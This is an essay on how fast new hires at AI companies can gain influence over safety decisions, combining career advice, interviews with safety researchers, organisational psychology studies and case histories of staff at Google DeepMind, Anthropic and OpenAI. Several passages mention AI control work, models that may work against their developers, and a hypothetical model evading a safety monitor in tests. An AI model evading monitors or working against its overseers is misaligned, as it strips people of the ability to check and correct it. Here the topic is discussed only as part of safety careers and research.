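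Departures free up some places, and there were many in 2026. Fortune's list of people who have left Google DeepMind includes David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo and had been there for nearly 13 years. In August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported a change at the top after a wave of pushback from employees. When a chief executive leaves, the advisers that person trusted lose part of their head start over newcomers. But newcomers gain from this only if the successor doesn't already have advisers, and a vacant senior job may well go to someone as eminent as Shazeer or Jumper.

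Late entrants probably have a better chance of gaining influence quickly by working on new subjects than by filling new headcount or vacant seats. Nanda notes that people who enter a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members extremely fast, largely regardless of how good they are. He was about the fourth person on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had more than 25 members by the time of his interview. When OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs in the summer of 2026, few people could have had years of experience with it. A researcher who joined that work at the start might be among those who understand it best by the following spring. Executives would then have good reason to ask the researcher what the monitor could miss, and the answer might affect whether a training run goes ahead. They would have much less reason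 to ask the researcher whether the company should slow down.

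## The view that a new hire can matter without swaying major decisions

A researcher who helps build such a monitor makes training a little safer, even if no executive ever asks for their opinion. A third view of late entry holds that this is reason enough to take the job. A company needs people to run tests, write safeguards and protect its models from theft, and a new hire can do this work well in their first year without being known to the chief executive.

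80,000 Hours has moved towards this view. In June 2023, it listed the chance to shape an AI company's approach to governance, security and standards as an attraction of working there, though it warned that people probably wouldn't influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior or could become so. Events over the following year made it more concerned about people working for these companies, and it published a substantial revision in August 2024. The new list of attractions leaves out shaping the company's approach. Instead, 80,000 Hours advises people who plan to do good there in other ways to treat influence as a bonus. This wording was still in place in September 2026.

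In both versions, 80,000 Hours says an employee can become part of an organisation's "conscience", and in 2024 it added that this is more likely at a smaller company. It also guesses that such a person should spend almost all their working time doing their job well, because criticism is more powerful when it comes from a high performer. So new hires should spend their first year in much the same way whether or not they hope for influence.

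80,000 Hours' more recent page *What should you do next?* sounds more enthusiastic about influence, and tells people at AI companies that their influence "may disappear soon". But its three examples, all from OpenAI, don't include a new hire changing a major decision. Two are people who left: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo. The third is current employees who raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities and got some clarifications and commitments.

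For a new hire to matter without swaying major decisions, their work itself has to reduce risk. 80,000 Hours thinks research, policy and security jobs aimed at catastrophic risks can do this even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. One hard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. It made models easier to control, but it arguably also sped up the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of research like this still reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

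Neel Nanda worries less about this. He told 80,000 Hours that safety research mostly aims to make models do what people want, which is also what customers pay for, so he would be suspicious of a technique that had no chance of making a model more useful. His test is whether the work advances safety more than capabilities. Rogero thinks most safety research at AI companies does badly by that standard. Anyone who agrees with Rogero should reject the view that a new hire can matter without swaying major decisions, as well as the hope of gaining influence, because being good at harmful work increases the harm.

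### Supporting the people who ask

At Google DeepMind, a few senior people deal with the rest of the company on safety, and most of the other safety staff do work that makes those people's requests easier to grant. For example, if a senior person wants a product team to adopt a new safeguard, a supporting researcher can run experiments to answer the team's questions, find a cheaper version and write the code, so that the team only has to accept a finished change. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this supporting work is in some ways much more time-consuming than navigating the organisation.

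Suppose a senior person can push for ten measures a year and gets three accepted. If four supporting staff supply enough evidence and code to raise that to six, together they have added three measures a year without needing to meet an executive. Another adviser competing for the same executives' time might well have added fewer.

Supporting staff can also change a major decision through work they do before anyone knows it is coming. Nanda expects many safety problems to show warning signs in testing, which gives a team time to prepare before the problem blocks a launch. If a researcher with no say in the decision has a good fix ready, the executives can launch with it instead of having to choose between a delay and a poor fix.

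This kind of work takes time to learn too. Nanda says academic research often requires only small, quick programming, whereas he thinks the ability to work in a huge codebase built by hundreds of people is hard to gain outside a large technology company. Someone who already has that ability could be useful within weeks, while a talented researcher fresh from a doctorate might take much of a year.

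### Why ideas are not the bottleneck

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, thinks his team's main difficulty is implementing safety measures. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded on December 4, 2025, he said the team has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do, but putting the ideas into practice is harder.

He explained this by describing how the company builds Gemini. The company has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run it on a single system. The model has to follow instructions, answer quickly, speak many languages, behave safely and meet perhaps a hundred requirements in total. A change that makes it safer can damage something seemingly unrelated. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, however much its leaders care about safety.

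Shah suggests that people who want something from an AI company should think of it as apathetic, although he believes his own company does care. He says they should explain exactly what the company needs to do and why this won't hurt its other goals. A junior person can do the testing that such an argument requires.

For this reason, Shah's team increasingly needs people who are happy to do the obvious thing and get it into the product, rather than people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Shah told Wiblin that software engineering had become more important relative to machine learning research over the previous year or two. Research judgement still matters, because someone has to determine whether a safeguard works.

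Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the team has since moved further towards getting things into production. It used to avoid Gemini's then-current priorities because working on them took a lot of effort and they seemed a poor guide to future risks. Now one part of the team looks for projects likely to carry over to future models and works closely with the Gemini teams to put them into use. Assessing severe risks and preparing safeguards, much of which Shah's team did itself in 2024, now involves a huge number of teams across Google. So the division of labour is probably less sharp than when Nanda described it, and a new hire may deal with product engineers fairly early.

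In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) expect to spend a growing share of their team's effort on putting research into practice. They have some roles for people who are stronger in engineering than in research. All their engineering interviews allow AI coding agents, and they expect most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. If agents can write much of the code, the scarce skills are presumably knowing which change to make, checking that it breaks nothing and getting the affected teams to agree. Getting that agreement still requires the trust of nearby engineers, which is much quicker to earn than an executive's.

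The team doesn't put much effort into gaining influence. Farquhar and Shah say that it prefers "knowledge over advocacy" and mainly tries to settle factual disagreements and develop techniques. In a later comment, Shah explained that this preference matters most for internal choices, such as how much time to spend networking to help get a safeguard into a product. He described it as preferring "wizard power rather than king power", roughly the ability to do things yourself rather than authority over other people. The team depends heavily on other people's cooperation, but Nanda considers Shah very influential, and Farquhar and Shah say they have significant support from leadership. A team with neither advantage might need to spend much more time building relationships.

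### Ten concerned people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside*, published on January 27, 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have bad intentions, asks what safety staff could do with almost no support. He imagines an AI company in a great hurry. The company sometimes talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its models are working against it, though ten of its employees do.

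Many start-ups let people do what they like as long as they get on with it, so Shlegeris thinks the ten would have some freedom. They would have very little political capital, but leaving them alone would be less trouble for the company than firing them. They would be limited to measures that are cheap and inconvenience nobody else, since the company would reverse anything that made another team's work harder. Within their own team, they could make things as complicated as they like.

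Shlegeris thinks ten such people, if really thoughtful, could substantially reduce the risk from that company. They could put safeguards in place, try to produce a model that people could trust with further safety work, or collect evidence of danger, which might win them more support. Concerned people outside the company would far outnumber them and could do much of the research for them.

He considers the scenario quite likely if transformative AI comes soon, because there may be no time to build more political will. Later that year, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) placed a similar scenario near the bottom of a scale of support. His Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan C, a company uses its lead of two to nine months for that work. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing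 power and hardly any institutional backing.

Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, ten of them are 1%, so 1% of the computing power is a natural starting point. Shlegeris had assumed 3%. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise the figure argued that the company would have other reasons to do some of what the ten wanted, so they could get more than their share. Shah guessed 0.3%, arguing that safety staff don't usually do the most computing-heavy research and that their work must be worth less to this company than other researchers' work, or other researchers would already be doing it.

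The average researcher at this company would have 0.1% of its computing power. Each of the ten would have three times that much if they shared 3%, but less than a third of it if they shared 0.3%. Shah didn't think this difference mattered much, because he believes people can do useful safety work with the smaller share.

Shah objected much more strongly to the other condition. In his experience, there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. Even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter agreed, and described a company where people move on as soon as something barely works, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. A third replied that Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. Shah conceded that some checks on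 the company's own use of its models would cause only a little inconvenience, especially if the same team also gave the company analysis it wanted.

Shah's argument seems stronger, because he has spent years trying to get safety measures adopted and Shlegeris's condition is very strict. If nearly everything useful burdens somebody, the ten will have to keep asking for favours, and their success will depend on how much other people like and respect them. Shah thought that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, though a well-chosen ten might. Someone who disagreed with him accepted that at least a few of the ten would need more hustle and political skill than safety researchers usually have. So even this modest plan needs some trust, but the group can share it, and a newcomer can rely on a colleague who is good at asking for favours if there is one.

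One commenter suggested that the company could also conclude that people who worry about misalignment always cause problems, and stop hiring them. Another pointed out that the company could block research showing that its models are dangerous, or forbid the ten staff members to publish it.

### Where another safety hire adds most

If new hires matter through their own work, how much each one adds should depend heavily on how many people already do that work. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside*, who has talked to many people who left AI companies because they found them too reckless, usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff. The commenter doesn't extend this advice to Anthropic, where one more person adds far less because many others would try to put reasonable safety measures in place anyway. Anthropic could still be a good place to do research that other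 companies can use.

Suppose that doubling a safety team always adds the same amount of safety. The eleventh person at one company would then add about 19 times as much as the 201st at another. This advantage would shrink if the company with the smaller team adopted less of its safety staff's work. If it adopted a tenth as large a share as the other company did, the eleventh person would add only about twice as much as the 201st. At a twentieth, the eleventh person would add slightly less than the 201st.

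As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours thinks it much better to work for a company that acknowledges the risks a person is worried about and has teams to address them. In 2024 it put OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind in this group, and Meta outside it. It also thinks the kind of job matters. Protecting a powerful model from thieves is probably good whoever owns the model, while working in communications for a reckless company probably isn't. Applicants should also watch for a change of role, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other jobs to people who applied for risk-reducing ones. A late entrant who joins only to do risk-reducing work would then have no reason to be there.

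Nanda told 80,000 Hours that every company building the most capable models should have an excellent safety team, but that many people would achieve little at a company with little interest in safety. He thinks the people who could do well there have experience of getting things done in organisations, and notice or create opportunities without waiting for instructions. They also need to be able to treat the work as a job and set aside important disagreements with colleagues, since someone who has to grit their teeth every morning will burn out and won't be very diplomatic.

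The last trait Nanda looks for is independent thinking. He can hold a view very different from his colleagues', but finds it takes active effort, and he advises anyone no better at this than he is to stay away from such companies. That probably rules out most people. It also means that the companies that most need another safety hire are the ones where an average applicant would do worst, so someone without these traits may do more good as the 201st member of a big team.

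### Depending on other people

Someone in a supporting role relies on the judgement of the people they support. Shah, for instance, thinks that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, which Wiblin contrasts with the view of most people working on AI safety. He is also sceptical of firm public commitments by AI companies, and thinks that the safety community puts too much emphasis on testing models before release. A new hire who considered both essential could spend years helping him win arguments against their own views.

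Farquhar and Shah try to avoid this by choosing candidates who are broadly enthusiastic about the team's approach. This makes the team happier but leaves fewer people who are likely to notice if the approach is wrong. They say that team members disagree significantly about the best plan, and that anyone can raise an objection and be heard. They also admit that their focus on future systems probably made them late to some valuable work on present ones. A newcomer who had seen this early would have needed to convince Shah, one or two levels above them, which is much more realistic than convincing a chief executive.

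The senior people may also leave. The safety staff who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 included several senior members of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours, they complained of a lack of support and had reportedly not received the share of computing power OpenAI had publicly promised them. OpenAI then dissolved the team, so the remaining staff lost their team as well as its leaders.

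If a senior person has a 20% chance of leaving each year, the chance that they leave within two years is 36%. If there are two such people and they decide independently, the chance of losing both in that time is only about 13%. But senior people often leave for the same reason, as they did at OpenAI, and in that case having two helps much less. Shah's team may be safer than most in this respect because so many other teams at Google now share its work.

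Some of a supporting researcher's work can remain useful after their senior colleagues leave. Other companies can still use a published technique, and a safeguard in a product keeps running until somebody removes it. In Shlegeris's careless company, somebody would remove the safeguard as soon as it got in another team's way and nobody senior was left to defend it. Removal is less likely if the product team has its own reasons to keep the safeguard.

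## What research on organisations says about newcomers

All three views depend on how long colleagues take to start listening to a newcomer. Even a researcher who only wants to get a safeguard into a product needs nearby engineers to take them seriously. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this kind of influence since the 1950s, mostly in student groups, banks and restaurants. They have measured whether a group follows someone's suggestion, or how a manager rates the person who made it, but not anyone's influence over a decision to release an AI model or pause a training run. MacMillan and colleagues (2020), who studied how employees warn leaders about threats, note that researchers have mostly looked at how leaders influence followers and rarely at the reverse.

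### Earning the right to disagree

Leaders seem to follow a group's rules closely, yet they are also the people who change them. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, argued that people first build up goodwill by doing what the group expects and doing it well, which later lets them disagree. He called this goodwill idiosyncrasy credit, and defined it as how far someone can depart from the group's expectations before the group punishes them.

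A person gains credit by being competent at the group's task, and also from qualities unrelated to it, such as status in the outside world or being good company. Recent departures from what the group expects reduce that credit, and if it reaches zero, the others stop seeing the person as a member. Hollander suggests that the same departure takes less credit from a respected member than from a marginal one.

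A new hire who objects in the first month therefore has less credit than one who waits, and loses more of it. Hollander gives no units, but suppose a new hire arrives with three credits and gains one a month through good work. An unpopular objection takes four credits from anyone who holds fewer than eight, and two from anyone who holds eight or more. Objecting in the first month would leave the new hire with nothing. After six months they would have nine credits, and objecting would leave them with seven. Waiting looks clearly better, unless the company decides the issue in month two.

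Hollander tested the idea in a 1960 experiment, *Competence and Conformity in the Acceptance of Influence*. He set up twelve groups, each with four male students and a fifth member who was secretly working for him. Over 15 rounds, each group had to agree on a choice that would win or lose points. The accomplice suggested the right answer in 11 of the rounds. In some groups he also broke procedural rules the members had agreed on, for example by speaking out of turn. Groups followed his suggestions more as his competence became clear. They followed him less if he had broken rules early on, but rule-breaking that began late barely reduced his influence.

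Twelve groups is a very small sample. When Wahrman and Pugh repeated the study with some changes in 1972, they found instead that a competent accomplice had more influence the earlier he started breaking rules, although the others liked him less. Breaking a rule may make people notice someone, which helps if that person then turns out to be right. So the advice to conform first has weaker support than its popularity suggests, at least where everyone soon learns who was right.

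The biggest difference from safety work is probably the speed of feedback. Hollander's students found out after every round whether the accomplice's suggestion had been good, but people rarely learn so quickly whether a warning about a dangerous model was right. His theory also doesn't cover how many months a newcomer needs to gain influence, because he deliberately ignored length of membership and treated all members as if they had been there from the start.

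Hollander also distinguishes what a group expects of everybody from what it expects of someone in a particular role, and this part of the theory is more encouraging for safety staff. In his example, a leader loses status by playing safe when the group wanted something new. Companies hire safety staff to find problems, so a tester who reports in the first month that a monitor misses a whole class of attacks is doing what colleagues expected, and a tester who finds nothing for half a year may lose credit. Telling colleagues that the company should stop training its next model is outside most testers' roles, so it would lose a tester much more credit than reporting a flaw in a monitor.

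People also have separate credit in each group they belong to. An objection that impresses the safety team can use up credit with the product team, whose cooperation the new hire may need next month. Hollander thinks a leader who goes against expectations needs the group to believe that the leader sincerely wants to belong. A new hire who tells everyone that they joined only to restrain the company gives colleagues a reason to doubt this.

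Hollander (1978) later added in *Leadership Dynamics* that groups tolerate an unusual course at first but are quicker to blame the leader if it fails. Safety staff are rather exposed to this, because if a company delays a release on their advice and nothing bad happens, the delay can look like a failure even if it prevented a disaster.

### The first two years in a new firm

The best field evidence on how long newcomers take to catch up comes from banking. *Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell, 2011) analyses personnel records from the US investment banking arm of a financial services company between 2003 and 2009. The main sample has 5,260 workers, including lawyers and IT staff as well as traders and bankers. The study compares external hires with workers promoted into similar jobs, controlling for rank, type of work, and hiring and turnover in each worker's group.

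Promoted workers got better ratings than outside hires for the first two years. Their ratings then converged, and the outside hires never did significantly better. This happened even though the outside hires had more education and experience, and the company initially paid them about 18% more.

The company rated people on their contribution (whether they met the year's targets), on their competence, and by ranking them against colleagues. The table shows Bidwell's regression coefficients as odds ratios. A ratio of 2.4, for example, means that a promoted worker's odds of a rating above any given level are 2.4 times those of a similar outside hire. A ratio of 1 means there is no gap.

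| Rating | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Gap closes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 years |
| Rank against colleagues | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 years |
| Competence | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 years |

These figures assume that the gap shrinks at a steady rate. When Bidwell estimated each year separately, he found convergence after two years, so the last column may be a little pessimistic.

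Bidwell thinks the gap arose because outsiders lacked skills that people can only learn inside a particular firm, such as how its systems work and how to deal with particular colleagues. Prejudice against outsiders doesn't seem to explain it, since the gap was largest for contribution, the most objective of the ratings, and slightly larger among traders and salespeople, whose profits and revenue are easy to count. When he followed the same individuals over time, he found that outside hires improved, so the convergence wasn't just due to the weakest ones leaving. In Time's *Why External Hires Get Paid More, and Perform Worse, than Internal Staff* (2012), he warned people considering changing employer that their skills are often much less portable than they think.

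Insiders who changed rank and moved to a different part of the company at the same time did little better than outsiders. Insiders seem to be effective in large part because they know a particular job and the people around it. If an AI company moves a product engineer to a safety team, that person may need nearly as long to settle in as someone from outside.

The averages are less discouraging for a strong candidate, because outside hires were much more likely than insiders to get below-median ratings but only slightly less likely to get the top one. Hires referred by an existing employee also ranked higher against their colleagues than other hires did, though their contribution and competence ratings were not significantly better. This fits the earlier observation that researchers whom safety staff have already mentored or worked with can start with some trust.

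Many people didn't stay long enough to catch up. In the data Bidwell used to analyse departures, about a fifth of workers left each year, roughly half of them involuntarily. At that rate, 37% would be gone within two years. Outside hires lost their jobs at a rate about 61% higher than promoted workers, and resigned at a rate 21% higher. These figures cover 2006 to 2009, so the financial crisis probably inflated the overall departure rate.

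Bidwell's estimates imply that outsiders who stayed were promoted at about 1.6 times the rate of people who had been promoted into the same kind of job, perhaps because the outsiders' greater experience made them ready for the next rank sooner. So an outside hire can gain seniority fairly quickly despite a slow start, though without necessarily being trusted to make decisions.

The two-year period could be shorter at an AI company than at a bank. When headcount more than doubles every year, many of a newcomer's colleagues are also still learning how the company works, and some of what longer-serving staff know is about systems the company has since replaced. Bidwell also found lower ratings for outside hires at another investment bank and a publishing company, using less detailed data, but none of these firms was tripling in size.

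Performance ratings measure how well someone does their job, and a person can do it well without any executive asking for their opinion. People need longer to show that they judge risk accurately than to show that they are competent, so a newcomer without a reputation from elsewhere probably shouldn't expect to be trusted on decisions before getting good ratings.

### How managers respond to a challenge

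A safety hire who has earned some credit will at some point want to use it to tell a manager that something should change. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) studied how managers react to suggestions. He distinguishes challenging suggestions, which aim to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive ones, which defend them.

The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises three studies by Burris. The first used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. Employees who made more challenging suggestions tended to get worse performance ratings, while those who made more supportive suggestions tended to get better ones. That could be because people who are doing badly complain more, so Burris also ran experiments. In one, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who spoke up in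 either a challenging or a supportive way. They saw the challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt that employee's ideas.

In the other experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how a small chain of bookshops should supply its new music department. Each student had a management role, such as chief of operations or warehouse manager. Again, team members who challenged got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

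However, a safety hire can sometimes delay a release without challenging anything, as Burris defines it. An employee who points out that the company has skipped a test its own safety policy requires is defending an accepted policy, which should make them look loyal. An employee who says the policy itself is too weak is challenging it, and the research suggests that managers would react worse to this. The distinction may matter less in practice, since a manager who badly wants to launch could feel threatened by either message.

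Studies disagree on whether speaking up helps employees. Burris and colleagues (2022) describe some in which supervisors reward it as effort beyond the job description, and others in which supervisors penalise it because it threatens the way things are done. One reason may be that employees and managers don't agree on who is speaking up. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) compared the views of 7,578 employees with those of 335 managers. It found favourable outcomes, measured by performance ratings and job losses, when both sides agreed that the employee spoke up a lot. A new hire who writes long internal documents about risk that their manager never reads is unlikely to get this benefit.

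The stakes can be much higher in an AI company than in a restaurant, where ignoring a good suggestion may lose the business a little money. An executive who ignores a correct warning about a model could cause a catastrophe, and knowing this may make some executives more willing to hear a challenge. But the company could also lose its lead over a rival by accepting the warning, which none of Burris's participants had to consider. A challenge is probably harder to accept when the company would lose more by accepting it, although these studies didn't test this.

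### When a team uses what a newcomer knows

*Team Receptivity to Newcomers* (Rink et al., 2013) reviews five decades of research on teams that take in new members. It distinguishes between a team's willingness to rethink how it works when someone joins, its use of the newcomer's knowledge, and its acceptance of the newcomer as one of the group. A team can be good at one of these and bad at another. Colleagues may invite a new safety researcher to lunch every day but never change an experiment because of anything the researcher said, so a warm welcome is weak evidence of influence.

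Teams are more open to a newcomer's ideas when their own have failed. In a 2004 experiment by Choi and Levine, small teams of students worked on a simulated air-surveillance task. The experimenters then replaced one member with an accomplice, who proposed a different strategy. Teams were more likely to adopt it if they had done badly with their old strategy, and if the experimenters had assigned them the old one instead of letting them choose it.

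Both conditions have parallels in AI companies. A containment failure shows that the existing safeguards weren't good enough, so the weeks after one may be an unusually good time for a new hire to propose something. Engineers might also give up a procedure they didn't design more readily than the executives who chose it would. If so, the people most willing to adopt a newcomer's ideas would be those with the least power to change company policy.

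A crisis can also make people rely more on leaders they already have. Hollander describes experiments in which groups of four students discussed the problems of an imaginary city and then heard that they had done well or badly. Elected leaders gained influence after bad news and lost it after good news. In a second experiment, the gain was brief because groups that saw no improvement got rid of the leader.

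After a crisis, existing advisers may gain influence first, and newcomers only if things keep going wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, a new hire at OpenAI may have had little say in the immediate response but a better chance of influence in the following months, when the company was still rewriting its rules and the limits of the first fixes had become clear.

### Trust before anyone has a record

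Some groups can't wait two years because their members have to rely on each other from the first day. A film crew or an aircraft crew, for example, may consist of people who have never met. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer called this "swift trust" in a 1996 chapter, *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*. They argued that people in such groups initially trust each other based on their roles rather than on evidence about each individual. A film crew assumes that a camera operator will do what camera operators normally do, and withdraws its trust if the operator lets them down. This is easier when the roles are clear and everybody is working towards the same deadline.

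The chapter is mainly theory, illustrated with examples. In 1999, Jarvenpaa and Leidner looked for swift trust in student teams whose members lived in different countries and communicated electronically. Members of some teams seemed to trust each other very early, but the trust was fragile.

AI companies also form temporary groups, for instance to investigate an incident or test a model before launch. Someone who joins one as a tester can expect colleagues to believe their test results almost immediately, because the company has given them that job. An appointment may even lower the standard people have to meet. In another experiment that Hollander describes, four-man groups prepared a defence for a student accused of cheating, with one member as spokesman. Members were likely to reject an elected spokesman unless he both seemed competent and got a good result, but they were satisfied with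 an appointed one who did either.

A late entrant may therefore be heard sooner by asking for a clearly defined role in a launch review than by trying to build a general reputation. A new tester who reports that a model evaded a monitor in 12 of 100 attempts doesn't need a long record to be believed, particularly if someone else can repeat the test. But if the tester concludes that the company should delay the release by three months, colleagues have no automatic reason to trust that judgement, because setting the release date isn't part of the tester's role.

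Swift trust also depends on people wanting the same thing. A film crew all want to finish the film, and a cockpit crew all want to land safely. The people in a launch review may all want to avoid a disaster, but some are also responsible for delivering the launch, so a safety hire who recommends a delay is asking them to give up a date they were counting on.

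## What happened to people who joined AI companies

Public records show roughly how long nine people took to gain influence after joining Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. The table gives each person's first influence that an outsider can check, such as an authorship credit, a policy or the leadership of a team. Someone may have had influence long before anybody wrote about it, and a title doesn't prove that executives act on a person's advice.

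| Person and company | Start | Standing before | First documented influence | Months between | Level of decision | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | No date given | Interpretability researcher, once at Anthropic | Took over his team | Several | Team's agenda | Still led the team in September 2025 |
| Kyle Fish, Anthropic | September 2024 | Helped launch an AI welfare organisation | Company's model welfare programme, April 2025 | 7 | Research programme | Commented on Claude's constitution |
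| Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic | By February 2025 | Well-known writer on AI; husband of Anthropic's president | Credit in Claude's constitution, January 2026 | 11 or more | Rules for training Claude | Nothing later on record |
| Joe Carlsmith, Anthropic | November 2025 | Led research on AI risk at a large funder | Lead author of Claude's constitution, January 2026 | 2 | Rules for training Claude | Still at Anthropic in March 2026 |
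| Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI | 2023 | Professor at MIT | Set up the Preparedness team, 2023 | Under 12 | Tests for catastrophic risk | Reassigned in July 2024 |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI | Head of Preparedness from July 2024 | Manager since 2009 | New Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | 9 | Company policy | Had stepped down by April 2025 |
| Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI | February 2026 | Technical staff at Anthropic | Head of Preparedness on arrival | 0 | Tests for catastrophic risk | OpenAI divided up the work by August 2026 |
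| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI | 2021 | Joined as a safety analyst | Head of safety systems, 2024 | About 36 | Safety organisation | Left in July 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | 2022 | Researcher at an AI safety organisation | None while employed | – | Asked for a change in company priorities | Quit in April 2024 |

### Quick starts at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, and told 80,000 Hours that he became a team lead by accident. He didn't know whether he would be good at it, and he attributes most of his success to luck. He has only an undergraduate degree, but he had already done three AI safety internships and worked at Anthropic, so he was a plausible choice to lead the team. The role gave him control of the team's research agenda, which is the easiest level of decision for a newcomer to reach.

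Fish joined Anthropic's alignment science team in mid-September 2024, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. His job was to investigate whether people might have moral obligations to AI systems, and what companies should do about it. 80,000 Hours describes him as the first full-time employee at any major AI company to focus on this, so no colleague had been doing the job longer. He was also already known in a very small field. A former colleague writes in *Anthropic's model welfare announcement* that Fish had helped launch Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, and had co-written a report urging AI companies to prepare for the possibility that their systems are conscious.

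Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, seven months after he started. His influence on this is hard to judge, because a company that hires someone full-time to work on model welfare has already decided to take the subject fairly seriously. The job and the programme may both have come from that decision. Anthropic has since promised to interview its models before retiring them and record their preferences. Commitments like this bind the company, but they take few resources and rarely interfere with other teams' work.

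### Who wrote Claude's constitution

Carlsmith's case looks like the best evidence that a newcomer can gain influence quickly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, posted in early November 2025, he announced that he would start at Anthropic in the middle of the month and help design Claude's character. On January 21, 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which lists him as one of two lead authors. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it in training and calls it the final authority on the subject, so it constrains many teams. Carlsmith helped write it within about ten weeks of arriving, and he was not an executive but a Member of Technical Staff, according to *Carlsmith CV*.

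According to the acknowledgements, however, Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text and led the project through several rounds of revision. She and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, had started the character project in 2023. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty, safety and concentrations of power, and was mainly responsible for revising a draft from autumn 2025.

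Anthropic was also using an earlier version of the constitution before Carlsmith could have done much. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that in late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Askell quickly confirmed that the document was part of the model's training. Carlsmith joined a project that was more than two years old, had a co-founder's backing and was a couple of months from publication, so he didn't have to persuade Anthropic that it needed a constitution.

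There is no evidence that Carlsmith worked on the text before he joined, though he could have commented informally, as 16 outsiders did. In his announcement he mentions no earlier contribution and describes the work as something he is going to try. But he had already spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, where he came to lead the team that examined how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Counting from when he began that work, he took about seven years to gain this influence.

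Carlsmith's opinions may have reached the final text, which contains a phrase similar to one in his announcement. He wrote there that in "a wiser, more prudent, and more coordinated world" no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. In a passage about how Anthropic treats Claude, the constitution says "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The acknowledgements don't identify who wrote that passage, and it may have been in the draft he inherited. If he wrote it, Anthropic published a milder version of his criticism, without the part about stopping companies.

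Carlsmith discusses a reason to doubt how much this kind of influence matters. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, which better instructions do little to prevent. He has some sympathy for this argument, but he thinks that even obedient models carry some risk of catastrophe, and that the instructions also affect how far people can misuse AI. He is also wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing when it would badly hurt the business. The constitution didn't test this, because publishing it probably did little harm to Anthropic's business.

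Karnofsky's case is harder still for an ordinary applicant to copy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was already well known for his *Most Important Century* essays, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research about AI. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had hired him to work on safety and responsible scaling. Askell and colleagues credit him with giving feedback throughout the drafting of the constitution and helping to coordinate people across the company to support its release. He had probably influenced other things by then, but such coordination needs trust from many teams, and he could do it within about a year.

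### Three heads of preparedness at OpenAI

OpenAI has several times given a recent arrival formal authority over its tests for catastrophic risk. The first was Mądry, whom StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* links to MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning. He set up the Preparedness team in 2023. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reports that OpenAI moved him to another research job the following July. He was in charge for less than a year, despite having an academic reputation, a new specialism and, going by that headline, a good relationship with the chief executive at some point.

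Candela took over that month and is the clearest example in the table of someone influencing written policy. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the new Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025. By then he had left the job to become an intern on a healthcare team. He wrote cheerfully about returning to building things after many years in management, so his move may not mean he had lost an argument. OpenAI had meanwhile consolidated its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years.

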